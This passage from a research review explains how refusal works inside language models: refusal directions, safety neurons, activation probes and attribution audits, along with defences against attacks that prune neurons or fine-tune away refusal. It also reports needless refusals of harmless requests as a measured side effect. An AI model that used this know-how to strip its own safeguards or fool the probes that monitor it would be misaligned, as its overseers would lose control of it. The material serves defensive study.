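Chen and colleagues describe this as restoring 90% of safety performance with about 5% of the neurons, but the results varied by model and test. On the main test, the copied neurons closed 102% of the gap between the two versions in Llama 2, 97% in Mistral and 81% in Gemma. On HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests, they closed between 71% and 82%.

The training method probably contributed to this result. It only rescaled activations inside the feed-forward layers, so everything the models learned about safety had to pass through the neurons under study. Commercial safety training usually changes other weights too, so the 5% figure may not hold there. The restriction may also explain why five training runs with different random seeds produced sets of neurons that overlapped by more than 95%, far more than the sets Yu and colleagues found in repeated searches of one model.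 The harm score does not measure how often the models refuse, since a reply can be safe without being a refusal.

#### Overlap with helpfulness

Chen and colleagues repeated the scoring after training on other kinds of preference data, covering helpfulness, reasoning and information extraction. The neuron rankings for safety and helpfulness were strongly correlated, while the other rankings were much less similar to them. The researchers then copied the activations of the neurons shared by safety and helpfulness from a model trained to be helpful into one trained to be harmless. The second model became more helpful and less safe. Copying in the opposite direction made the helpful model safer and less helpful.

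Helpfulness and safety therefore use many of the same neurons, but at different activation values. Chen and colleagues suggest that this overlap explains the "alignment tax", the loss of helpfulness that often accompanies safety training. The overlap may also affect the removal experiments. Changing a shared neuron's value can strengthen one behaviour at the expense of the other, but deleting the neuron would harm both, so removing crudely selected weights could easily damage instruction following along with refusal.

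### One direction or several

Wollschläger and colleagues looked for further refusal directions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. Two arrows on the graph paper that both control refusal mark out a wedge, and the question is whether every arrow inside it controls refusal too. A cone is the equivalent in more dimensions. The researchers found such cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, although the weakest directions in a cone became less effective as dimensions were added, especially in smaller models. Refusal is therefore not limited to one direction, but five dimensions is still very few out of the 1,536 or 5,120 in a model's activations.

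A model can have several refusal directions without having several independent refusal mechanisms. Changing an activation along one of two perpendicular directions leaves its component along the other unchanged at that layer, but later layers can mix the two. When Wollschläger and colleagues suppressed one of two perpendicular refusal directions, the other also weakened in later layers. They therefore counted two directions as independent only if suppressing either one left the expression of the other unchanged at every layer they examined.

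Several directions came close to meeting this standard and affected refusal clearly more than random ones. Each new direction tended to be weaker than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, suppressing several together had more effect than suppressing one, which is consistent with their contributing separately. Wollschläger and colleagues caution that they searched for all the directions using the same example replies, which may have kept them from finding more distinct mechanisms.

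Models also decline requests for reasons that have nothing to do with harm. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 categories of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Some categories concerned crime or hate speech, while others covered requests too vague to answer or questions that assume the model has a body. Each category had its own direction. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6. A cosine of 1 means that two directions are the same, 0 means that they are at right angles, and 0.5 means that they are 60 degrees apart.

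Adding almost any of these directions made the models refuse more often. Gemma 2 refused at least 92% of harmful requests and at least 93% of harmless ones with each of the 11 directions. There were exceptions in the other models. For example, the direction for incomplete requests left Qwen's refusal rates about where they started, at 50% and 47%. Overall accuracy stayed close to 50% throughout, because the models didn't get any better at choosing what to refuse. The wording of the responses varied with the direction. One direction produced reminders that the model isn't human, and another produced short expressions of confusion.

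Suppression separated the categories more clearly. Suppressing a direction from a single category ended at most 14% of refusals in Gemma 2, 39% in Llama 3 and 74% in Qwen. Suppressing a direction common to all the categories ended 81%, 70% and 87%. Joad and colleagues also examined the activations with sparse autoencoders, tools that rewrite a long list of activations as a combination of a few learned features. They found a small set of features that many kinds of refusal share, and a larger set that appear in only one or a few kinds.

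#### Models that reason before answering

In the chat models from the 2024 experiments, the decision to refuse had to form before the first word of the reply. Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they reply, so the decision can also form there. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) gave four such models 1,946 prompts and generated five chains of thought per prompt and five replies per chain. Replies that followed the same chain agreed with one another much more than replies that shared only the prompt, so the decision forms partly in the written reasoning.

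On prompts where the reasoning affected the outcome, the outcome became fixed at different points in different models. In a model that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence of reasoning often settled it, and two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning could lead to opposite results. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the outcome became fixed more gradually.

Suppressing a single direction still increased harmful compliance in all four models, but less reliably than in ordinary chat models. It also typically lowered the model's score on harmless reasoning tests by 5 to 30%. The clean separation between refusal and other abilities that Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 may therefore depend partly on models having to decide immediately whether to refuse. However, four models are a small sample, and they differ from the earlier ones in age and training.

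### A small handle on a distributed mechanism

*A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that a single neuron can be enough to gate refusal. Such findings are compatible with the evidence that refusal involves many parts of the network, because a small component can control a much larger mechanism.

Suppose 1,000 neurons each add 0.007 to the component along the refusal direction, for a total of 7, and the model refuses when the total is above 4. Deleting any 100 of these neurons leaves 6.3, so the model still refuses. Setting the component to zero removes the sum of all 1,000 contributions, so the model stops refusing.

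The forum post by Arditi and colleagues proposes that many kinds of harmful request feed one intermediate feature, which then triggers refusal. The group had first searched for individual neurons and attention heads but found only the rough outlines of a circuit. They would see roughly this result if many parts each contributed a little, but a poor search method could also produce it.

The same reasoning applies when several routes lead to refusal. Suppose a model refuses if either of two signals is above 4, and each signal is 5.5, the sum of a shared part of 3.5 and a separate part of 2. Suppressing one of the separate parts leaves the other signal at 5.5, so the model still refuses. Suppressing the shared part lowers both signals to 2, so the model no longer refuses. For a harmless request with both signals at zero, adding 5 to either one causes a refusal.

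This toy model reproduces the main pattern in the results of Joad and colleagues. Almost any refusal direction can cause refusals when added, a direction from one category usually removes only some refusals, and the common direction removes most. The model also shows why addition is the easier test to pass, since an added signal needs only one working route to refusal, while suppression must block every route.

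### Judging a request harmful and refusing it

A model may refuse a request because its activations represent the request as harmful, but harmfulness and refusal need not be the same signal. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. Activations at the end of the user's request grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, while those just before the reply began grouped by whether the model was going to refuse.

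Adding either a harmfulness direction or a refusal direction made models refuse harmless requests, so Zhao and colleagues could not distinguish the two by refusal rates. They instead followed each harmless request with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

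A commenter on the paper's forum post objected that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may act fairly shallowly, by making the model produce words associated with refusing. If the direction pushes the model towards "No" whatever its judgement of harm, the answer cannot show that this judgement stayed the same. The test still shows that the two directions have different effects, which is the main claim.

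Later work on other models also found that the harm and refusal signals are largely separate. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.16 between the two signals in OpenAI's gpt-oss. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports a cosine of at most 0.10 between the harm direction in a multilingual model and the change in activations that accompanies a refusal. This separation could explain how a model detects harm in several languages but refuses unevenly across them. Wollschläger and colleagues showed that signals at angles near 90 degrees are not necessarily independent. There is direct evidence that harm and refusal are linked, since adding the harm signal causes refusals.

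Zhao and colleagues also found that fine-tuning models to accept harmful requests left the internal harmfulness signal largely unchanged. A model can therefore stop refusing a request while still representing it as harmful, as tests on pruned models by Orgad and colleagues had already suggested. *HARC* (2026) describes a fine-tuning defence that ties the harmfulness and refusal directions together, which makes it harder for an attack to suppress one without the other.

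### Detecting harmful requests from activations

If a model represents harm internally, a small classifier called a probe can detect it even when the model does not refuse. Chen and colleagues trained a probe on the activations of their safety neurons at the end of the prompt to predict, before the model began its reply, whether that reply would be harmful. Blocking the replies that the probe flagged made the remaining ones safer on every dataset they tested, including for models that already had safety training.

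Zhao and colleagues built a detector from the harmfulness signal and compared it with Llama Guard 3, a language model trained to classify unsafe text. On harmful requests disguised by persuasion, their detector was right 75% of the time for Qwen2, while Llama Guard 3 was right 17.8% of the time. This was one of the detector's strongest results. Across all the tests, they describe it as competitive with Llama Guard and sometimes better.

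Companies have adopted probes mainly because they need little extra computation. A text monitor runs a second language model over the conversation, whereas a probe reuses activations that the first model has already computed. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) presents probes as a faster, less expensive alternative to text monitors. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) uses probes to check replies as the model writes them and averages the scores over neighbouring tokens, so that one odd token doesn't set off an alarm.

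Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed recent figures in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*. They trained a probe with about 350,000 parameters to monitor Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model from Reflection AI. They divided long conversations into short passages and labelled each one, so that a conversation in which the model refused a harmful request would not count as harmful throughout. With the alarm set to flag at most 5% of a difficult set of harmless conversations, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages and a text monitor caught 72.7%. Running the probe on an additional processor reduced the model's output speed by 0.6% with 64 simultaneous users.

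In a replay of attacks on Beam, the estimated success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56%, counting every attack the probe flagged by the end of the reply as blocked. The comparison with the text monitor probably favours the probe, because an automated judge applying the company's own policy labelled both the training and test data. A text monitor trained on the same labels might have narrowed the gap.

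False alarms are a more general problem. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested simple probes in four model families. Probes trained on a base model worked about as well on two of its successors, a chat model and a reasoning model, even though further training had rotated the safety direction by up to 35 degrees. However, on an independent set of prompts, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. A threshold set on one dataset also did not transfer to another, so operators would have to recalibrate the probe on their own traffic.

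Anyone running downloaded weights can leave out a probe, just as they can leave out an input filter. A probe is more useful to a company that hosts open-weight models for other people, including copies that customers have fine-tuned. If the harmfulness signal survives fine-tuning as well as Zhao and colleagues found, the company could still detect harmful requests to a model that no longer refuses them.

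## Audits of whether attribution scores find causes

A probe can detect harmful instructions from activations that have no effect on whether the model refuses. Wei and colleagues recorded the output of each of the 1,024 attention heads in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on harmful and harmless instructions, and trained a probe on each head. More than half of the probes distinguished the two with over 95% accuracy. But removing the heads with the most accurate probes eliminated fewer refusals than their main method did for the same loss of ordinary ability, which suggests that a probe's accuracy does not reliably indicate how much a head contributes to refusal.

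This is not so surprising, because once an early part of the network has written information about harm into the residual stream, hundreds of later heads can pick it up, whether or not they use it. The comparison is also slightly biased against the probes, since removing a head, which holds about two million weights in this model, takes away much else too. Wei and colleagues themselves suggest looking at smaller units.

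Attribution scores should do better, since they estimate how much a part contributes and not just what it contains. But they are only estimates, and the example of two redundant detectors showed that they can be badly wrong. In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar and colleagues checked a range of attribution scores against ablation.

### Removing the lowest-ranked and highest-ranked rows

Eswar and colleagues compared seven ways of ranking weight rows in five base models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. Four rankings ignore the model's final output: random order, average weight size, weight size times activation size, and mean activation (the average size of a row's output). The other three are integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation, and a consensus that averages their ranks.

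For each ranking, they set the lowest-ranked rows to zero, without any retraining, and measured perplexity on ordinary text. They then did the same to an equal number of the highest-ranked rows in an intact copy. A good ranking should produce little damage in the first test and a lot in the second:

validity gap = perplexity without the highest-ranked rows − perplexity without the lowest-ranked rows

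They also measured stability, the correlation between a ranking computed from 8 text samples and one computed from 128. A value of 1 means the order did not change. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B with 30% of the rows removed.

| Ranking | Stability | Perplexity without lowest-ranked rows | Perplexity without highest-ranked rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | not applicable | 762,286 | 645,432 |
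| Weight size times activation size | 0.9998 | 360,083 | 976,078 |
| Mean activation | 0.994 | 139,874 | 930,749 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.913 | 830 | 8.32 million |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 97.8 | 1.40 million |
| Consensus of the last two | 0.945 | 66.1 | 1.54 million |

Removing the rows ranked as dispensable by mean activation gave Llama 3.1 a perplexity of 139,874, although the ranking was almost perfectly stable. That is slightly worse than giving every token the same probability, which would produce a perplexity of about 128,000, the approximate size of the model's vocabulary. The consensus ranking was less stable, but using it gave a perplexity of 66.1. A ranking can be perfectly stable without identifying causes, as it would be if rows were ranked by their position in the file, so measuring stability is easy but can't replace ablation.

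Safety regions can also appear stable because the test data are similar. Li and colleagues measured how the overlap between safety regions shrank as they added more collections of harmful requests. With one row-level method, the last of nine collections from a single source reduced the overlap by only 3.3%, so the search seemed to be converging on a common set. When they reversed the order and added a collection from a different source last, the overlap fell by 23.7%.

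The validity gap does not summarise these results very well. The gap for integrated gradients (1.4 million) is less than double that for mean activation (about 791,000), yet the damage from removing their lowest-ranked rows differs about 1,400-fold. Any perplexity far above 128,000 means that the model is destroyed, so the damage from removing low-ranked rows is more informative. Even those rows are dispensable only relative to the others. Removing 30% of rows by consensus reduced average accuracy on eight tasks from 67% to 39%, while the rankings that ignore the output reduced it to about 30%.

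#### Rows or layers

A ranking could do well simply by choosing the right layers. To check, Eswar and colleagues removed as many rows from each layer as the method had, but chose them at random. For integrated gradients, this control raised perplexity from 97.8 to 1,301, so the choice of individual rows mattered. For relevance propagation, the control gave a perplexity of 459, better than the 830 from the method's own rows. On this model, relevance propagation's advantage over the cruder rankings seems to have come from its choice of layers.

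Another possible objection is that zeroing rows puts a network into states that did not occur in training, so the damage might come from that disruption rather than from losing anything important. Eswar and colleagues reply that both halves of the test cause the same kind of disruption, so its effect cancels when one result is subtracted from the other. That is doubtful when the two perplexities differ by a factor of thousands. The random rows are a better answer, because zeroing them causes a similar disruption but does not reproduce the low damage seen with integrated gradients.

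### Installing refusal

A row can matter for predicting text without being involved in refusal. The second audit therefore used 64 matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests and scored rows by the difference between the two, so that contributions common to both would cancel. The goal was to install refusal by deleting rows, which is possible because some rows make a model more likely to comply. Eswar and colleagues tried this in four instruction-tuned models on hate, crime, adult, medical and legal requests.

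Before editing, Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate for risky requests ranged from 2.4% in the legal category to 48.8% in the hate category. Edits based on attribution raised the refusal rates for hate and crime to between 82% and 95%, while the model refused at most 8% of the matched harmless requests. Deleting the rows with the highest mean activation instead lowered the refusal rate for hate to 12.4%.

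The researchers then repeated the relevance-propagation edit with random rows from the same layers, using three draws for each kind of request. Deleting the attributed rows produced higher refusal rates every time, at 81% against 27% for hate, 93% against 26% for crime and 50% against 4% for adult content. These margins somewhat exaggerate the gain. For hate, random deletion lowered the refusal rate below the original model's, so the 54-point lead over the control corresponds to a gain of about 33 points over the original model.

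The lead was largest for medical requests, at 77% to 0.3%, but that result is harder to interpret. The medical and legal edits had to remove so many rows that the model could no longer solve any school mathematics problems and scored about 45 points lower on a knowledge test. Random deletion on that scale also broke the model, so the comparison is between two broken models, one of which still produces refusals.

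The hate and crime edits also lowered accuracy on school mathematics by 22 to 34 points and raised refusals of harmless requests, on a test designed to provoke them, from 30% to between 57% and 88%. The edits had looked much more selective on the matched harmless requests. Eswar and colleagues also point out that the scoring and the refusal classifier both depend on typical refusal wording, so a model that had only learned to open its replies with such wording would pass. They consider this unlikely because the edited models also refused requests from 45 categories that the scoring had not used. But a general habit of opening with a refusal would carry over to new categories as well, and it would also increase needless refusals, as happened here.

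Relevance propagation and integrated gradients both installed refusal, yet they chose largely different rows. The overlap between their top 1% of rows, measured as intersection over union, was 3 to 6%, compared with about 0.5% for random sets. Each pair of sets therefore had roughly 6 to 11% of its members in common. Eswar and colleagues conclude that refusal is redundant and connect this with evidence for several refusal directions. However, their edits remove rows that suppress refusal. There could be many ways to remove that suppression even if only one mechanism produces refusals, so the result is weaker evidence that the mechanism itself is redundant.

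### Four criteria for a causal claim

A claim that certain rows cause a behaviour can mean several things, and each needs its own test.

| Criterion | What it requires of a set of rows | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | Editing the set is enough to change refusal as predicted | Make the edit and count replies |
| Specific | The same edit to random rows in the same layers is not enough | Compare with matched random rows |
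| Necessary | Every edit that produces the change includes these rows | Look for an edit elsewhere that works |
| Unique | No other set of rows would do | Search for alternative sets |

Suppose editing both rows A and B ends refusal, and so does editing both A and C, but no edit that leaves out A does. Row A is then necessary, but neither pair is unique. Eswar and colleagues claim only that their rows are sufficient and specific, and the small overlap between their two methods' results is evidence against any stronger claim.

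The meaning of "necessary" varies between papers. Orgad and colleagues call weights necessary if removing them ends a behaviour. In the table's terms, this shows that the edit is sufficient. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) uses "necessary" in the same way for 50 neurons in Qwen3 4B. Ablating them reduced the model's preference for refusal words over compliant ones by 64%, compared with 0.2% for random neurons in the same layers. Copying their activations from harmful prompts into harmless ones made the model refuse all six harmless prompts tested. This is good evidence that the neurons influence refusal in both directions, though six prompts are few and the experiment does not rule out other sets of neurons with similar effects.

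"Specific" is also ambiguous. If editing the selected rows works better than editing random ones, the choice of rows matters, but the edit may still damage other abilities, as the loss of mathematics showed. Li and colleagues treat preserving other abilities as a separate requirement, which they call locality.

#### What a random control can miss

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) describes a group of neurons that passed the random control because the model needed their steady output. Setting these 12 selected neurons to zero in Qwen3 0.6B reduced its preference for the right answer to questions about capital cities by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. Yavuz then gave the selected neurons the values they took on questions about other capitals, which also had almost no effect. The neurons had nearly the same activations whatever the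 question, so they gave the model no information about the city.

Rows that affect refusal could be like this. Scoring the difference between harmful and harmless requests reduces the risk. A more direct test than zeroing a row would be to replace its output with its value on a matched harmless request. *Perturbation Probing* comes closer to this test because it copies activations between prompts.

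In a second experiment, Yavuz took groups of 12 neurons that changed the answers to two-step questions and tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. The whole group was rarely needed. Among the questions where the full group worked, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer for 3 of 10 questions in one model, 7 of 10 in another and 7 of 8 in a third. Such pairs were more common when the model was less confident of its answer, although Yavuz chose the cut-off for confidence after seeing some of the data.

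#### Whether alternatives are interchangeable

Even very small networks can have several valid explanations. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examined networks that had learned a simple logical function. It found many circuits that computed the function perfectly, and several valid interpretations of a single circuit. This matters less if the alternatives all do the same thing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that structurally different circuits were interchangeable in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, but *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that the circuits it studied were not.

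The row sets in the refusal audit do not look fully interchangeable. For adult content on Llama 3.1 8B, Eswar and colleagues could not find an edit based on integrated gradients that kept refusals of matched harmless requests to the 10% limit, but they found one based on relevance propagation. Integrated gradients worked better in nine of ten comparisons on the two smallest models, and the two methods were evenly matched on the two larger ones. An attribution method that works on one model therefore needs to be tested again on other models.

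### Where a behaviour is and where to edit

Doubts about whether attribution scores find causes predate the work on refusal. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether knowing where a model stores a fact helps in changing it. They used causal tracing to locate 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, had learned. For each fact, they corrupted the subject's name in the prompt, restored the original activations in a few layers at a time, and measured how much the probability of the right answer recovered. They then edited individual layers to make the model state something false instead.

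Tracing did not predict where editing would work. At the layer the editing method normally uses, the correlation between tracing results and editing success was −0.13. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

Edits scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other tasks, including erasing a fact, where success depended less on the layer. Tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. They suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that accumulates in other layers, and conclude that tracing and editing answer different questions. Tracing can correctly identify where the model carries a fact without identifying the best place to change it.

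Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, asked whether a successful edit shows that a behaviour is located where the edit was made. They studied truthfulness in a 7-billion-parameter model, using probes to select 16 of its 1,024 attention heads. A simple edit worked much better on the selected heads than on random ones. When they optimised the edit for each set of heads, it often worked as well on random heads as on the selected ones, and about as well as an edit that could use every head. They also tried 24 random heads one at a time and found five that were just as effective alone, none of which had high probe accuracy.

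So a random control can fail under a weak edit and succeed under a strong one. This is a serious problem for studies that train an edit and then claim to have located a behaviour, because an optimised edit can write a new behaviour into a part that had no role in the old one. It is less serious for the refusal audit, because setting a row to zero cannot write anything. Returning weights to their base values, as Arora and colleagues did, is similarly restricted. Both kinds of edit are therefore better evidence of what the existing weights were doing.

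### The dispute over a distinct safety subspace

The 2024 removal experiments suggested that much of refusal depends on a small, separable part of the model. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) seemed to reach the opposite conclusion. They took the difference between the chat and base weights of five Llama and Qwen models and found its main directions, which define a subspace (everything that can be made by combining them). They then tested whether these directions were specific to safety.

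They fine-tuned each chat model on harmful answers and, separately, on mathematics. For each resulting change in the weights, Δ, they calculated the share that lay in the subspace:

share = ‖PΔ‖² / ‖Δ‖²

Here P keeps only the part of the change that lies in the subspace. If the subspace were specific to safety, it should contain a larger share of the harmful change than of the mathematical one. It contained about the same share of each, and so did random subspaces of the same size.

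The main directions influenced behaviour more than random ones. The paper reports that in Llama 2 7B, the largest quarter of the directions preserved about 36% of the harmful training's effect, compared with 10% for a random quarter. For the mathematics training, the figures were 40% and 30%. In Llama 3.2 1B, using the main directions instead of random ones raised the share preserved more for mathematics (from 13% to 35%) than for harmfulness (from 24% to 39%). Ponkshe and colleagues interpret such directions as ones along which any training has a strong effect.

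They also compared the changes with each other, and those from harmful and mathematical training overlapped most. If safety had its own subspace, the changes from safety training and harmful training should have shared it, because the two push refusal in opposite directions. Activations for two collections of harmful prompts also did not consistently resemble each other more than they resembled activations for mathematics problems.

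#### Possible reconciliations

Before removing anything, Wei and colleagues excluded weights that ordinary tasks need, whereas Ponkshe and colleagues started from everything that chat training had changed, so a small component for refusal could easily be lost among larger changes. They tried to deal with this by training base models on safe answers alone, but that training was weak. On a harmfulness scale from 1 (least) to 5 (most), it moved Llama 2 7B only from 4.27 to 3.54, while Meta's own chat model scored 1.74. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about models with strong refusal training. A second version, with preference tuning on a 1-billion-parameter model, gave the same pattern.

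However, excluding ordinary abilities does not produce a stable set of weights, since Li and colleagues' ten searches found sets that overlapped little. Repeated searches may each separate refusal from other abilities without finding the same weights.

Training methods may also matter. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave existing chat models further refusal training, either by changing all the weights or by training only a small low-rank addition (LoRA). In Llama 3.1 8B, both methods cut the success rate of one set of attacks from 18.3% to below 1%. Full training also reduced the score on a knowledge test from 54.5 to 9.3, partly because the model began refusing harmless questions, while LoRA left it at 53.5. The low-rank addition was largely at right angles to the main directions of the existing weights. This shows that refusal training can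 be fairly separate from other abilities, but it concerns an addition to a model that already refused, not the original training.

A more theoretical proposal is that the separation exists but is hard to find in the original activations. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) proves that a safety subspace can be recovered almost exactly from the features of a sparse autoencoder, while a search in the original activations always leaves some error. The proof assumes that activations are sparse combinations of meaningful concepts, so it offers a possible explanation for both findings but does not establish that this explanation is correct.

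Ponkshe and colleagues offer the explanation with the best experimental support. They accept that researchers can find directions that strongly affect refusal in a particular model, but dispute the further assumption that these directions form a safety-only subspace that stays in place when training continues. Wei and colleagues had already found evidence against that assumption. They froze the weights with the highest refusal scores, up to about two thirds of the total, and fine-tuned the rest on ordinary instructions. Attack success still reached 89%, compared with 94% when nothing was frozen. Removing the high-scoring weights ends refusal in the finished model, but freezing them during fine-tuning did not preserve it, probably because changes to the other weights bypassed them.

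## Training that spreads refusal across more of the network

Developers can compute attribution scores before they release a model, and several groups have tried to use them to protect refusal. The most direct way is to find the weights that matter for refusal and stop later training from changing them.

### Protecting the located weights

Wei and colleagues' freezing experiment on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model shows how quickly this protection fails. The table gives the attack success rate in normal use after fine-tuning on ordinary instructions and answers.

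| Share of weights frozen | 10 training examples | 50 training examples | 100 training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 19% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing two thirds of the weights more than halved attack success after 10 examples but made little difference after 100, which is still very little fine-tuning. Some of the protection at 10 examples may have nothing to do with refusal, because a model probably learns less from so few examples when most of its weights can't change.

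Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways that bypass the frozen weights. Suppose the frozen weights produce a refusal signal of 6, the other weights produce a compliance signal c, and the model refuses when 6 − c is above 4. At first c is 0, so the model refuses. The training examples contain only helpful answers, so training raises c. Once c reaches 2, the model complies, even though the refusal signal is still 6.

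The experiment did not trace such a route, but a study of toxic language makes the idea more plausible. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, by Yang, Sondej and colleagues, examined how preference tuning makes four models less toxic. The neurons that earlier work had identified as toxic accounted for only 2.5% to 24% of the effect, and the rest came from shifts in activation across all the feed-forward neurons. If training can change one behaviour mostly through neurons not previously linked to it, it can probably weaken refusal in the same way.

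Freezing also works only if the person doing the training agrees to it. It could help a company that fine-tunes models for its customers, but anyone who has downloaded the weights can train all of them.

*Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron* (2025) proposes strengthening the located neurons with further safety training. This does not protect them from deletion. In *No Single Neuron of Failure* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026), four pruned Qwen 2.5 models with strengthened neurons answered 251 to 273 of 313 harmful requests, compared with 248 to 279 for pruned models without strengthening. In a test of needless refusals, strengthening also raised the 7-billion-parameter model's refusal rate on harmless prompts from 4.0% to 36.8%.

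### Training with the located neurons switched off

Wei and colleagues proposed a different goal, making the parts of the network behind refusal harder to isolate. They also suggested measuring how brittle a model's safety is by the size of this critical region.

SafeNeuron, a method that Wang, Liang and colleagues published in February 2026, aims to spread refusal across more of the network. The developer finds the neurons that respond differently to harmful and harmless requests, freezes them, and continues preference tuning. Further learning has to happen in the rest of the network, which should give the model additional ways to refuse. However, the frozen neurons stay active during training and still help the model refuse, so the training may do little to build a complete replacement for them.

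Xie and colleagues take that help away. Their method, distributed safety alignment, begins by scoring each feed-forward neuron with the gradient of the refusal loss L, which is low when the model is likely to refuse. Unlike the earlier gradient score, which takes the absolute value, this one counts a neuron with activation a only if switching it off should raise L:

score = average of max(0, −a × dL/da)

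A neuron with an activation of 2 and a slope of −0.5 scores 1, because switching it off should make refusal less likely. If the slope is +0.5 instead, the neuron scores 0 because it makes refusal less likely.

The developer then switches off the 8,000 highest-scoring neurons, about 1.5% of the feed-forward neurons in Qwen 2.5 7B, for all of training. The developer also applies a standard technique called dropout to the remaining neurons. Each has a 15% chance of being off at any given token, and the ones that stay on have their activations scaled up to compensate. The model trains on harmful requests paired with refusals and on ordinary requests paired with helpful answers. Only the feed-forward weights change. After training, the developer switches every neuron back on, so the finished model runs at normal speed.

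Switching off a fixed set could simply move refusal into another small set, and dropout is there to prevent this. Suppose the refusal signal is the sum of contributions c_i from individual neurons. Dropping neurons at random with probability p leaves the average signal the same but makes it fluctuate:

variance = p / (1 − p) × Σ c_i²

Six neurons that contribute 1 each and 600 neurons that contribute 0.01 each both produce a signal of 6. The squared contributions sum to 6 for the small group and 0.06 for the large one, so with p = 0.15 the variances are about 1.06 and 0.011. Fluctuations raise the average loss, because a drop in the signal increases the loss more than an equal rise reduces it. Training therefore favours the large group.

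The same sum limits how much pruning can weaken the signal, since removing K neurons lowers it by at most √(K × Σ c_i²). For five neurons, the limit is about 5.5 in the small group and 0.55 in the large one. Xie and colleagues offer this as a local explanation, not a guarantee, because neurons in a real network interact, so their contributions do not simply add up.

### Results after pruning

To test the defence, Xie and colleagues searched each finished model for safety neurons again, using two measures, and removed every neuron that either one selected. The defence reduced the number of harmful requests answered from between 248 and 279 out of 313 to at most 30 on four Qwen 2.5 models, and from between 176 and 221 to at most 37 on three Llama models.

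The defended Qwen 2.5 7B remained useful. It solved 80.7% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 73.6% for the original, and still solved 81.8% after pruning. Damage from pruning therefore doesn't explain why it declined harmful requests. Its needless refusals rose only from 4.0% to 4.8%.

*Mask2Shield* (Ying, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method without dropout. It switches off the located neurons only while the model trains on harmful requests. For ordinary requests, the whole network runs, and training keeps its answers close to those of the original model. The table shows how many of 313 harmful requests each model answered after the combined pruning test. The first four columns of results come from Xie and colleagues, and the last comes from Ying and colleagues.

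| Model | Unaltered | Preference tuning for safety | SafeNeuron | Distributed safety alignment | Mask2Shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 248 | 175 | 137 | 30 | 2 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 252 | 203 | 151 | 10 | 4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 279 | 245 | 183 | 9 | 35 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 270 | 255 | 56 | 18 | 44 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 210 | 131 | 114 | 37 | 4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 176 | 22 | 20 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 8B | 221 | 142 | 54 | 7 | 1 |

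SafeNeuron's advantage over ordinary preference tuning varied widely. It cut successful attacks from 255 to 56 on the largest Qwen model but only from 22 to 20 on Llama 3.2 3B. Both papers give the same figures for SafeNeuron, but these are a single set of measurements, because Ying and colleagues say they copied theirs from the original SafeNeuron paper.

Comparing the last two columns is risky because the two groups got different results even for unaltered models. After pruning, the unaltered Gemma 7B answered 62 harmful requests in the tests by Xie and colleagues and 210 in those by Ying and colleagues. Both new methods do much better than SafeNeuron on most of these models, but the table can't show which is better.

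At least one outside group has tested SafeNeuron. In *NeuronGuard*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) pruned three models using a different way of selecting neurons. Attack success was 21% to 28% with SafeNeuron and 81% to 89% with no defence. After repeated rounds of searching and pruning on Llama 3.1 8B, the SafeNeuron figure reached 42%. Distributed safety alignment dates only from August 2026, and so far only its developers seem to have reported results.

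#### How much redundancy contributes

Spreading refusal explains only part of the low numbers for distributed safety alignment. Xie and colleagues also trained Qwen 2.5 7B on their data with no neurons switched off, and with only one of the two kinds of disturbance. These versions each answered between 21 and 38 harmful requests after pruning, compared with 279 for the unaltered model and 9 for the full method. Ordinary fine-tuning on refusals and helpful answers accounts for at least 241 of the 270 attacks that the full method prevented. Switching off neurons and applying dropout still helped, but much less than the comparison with the unaltered model suggests.

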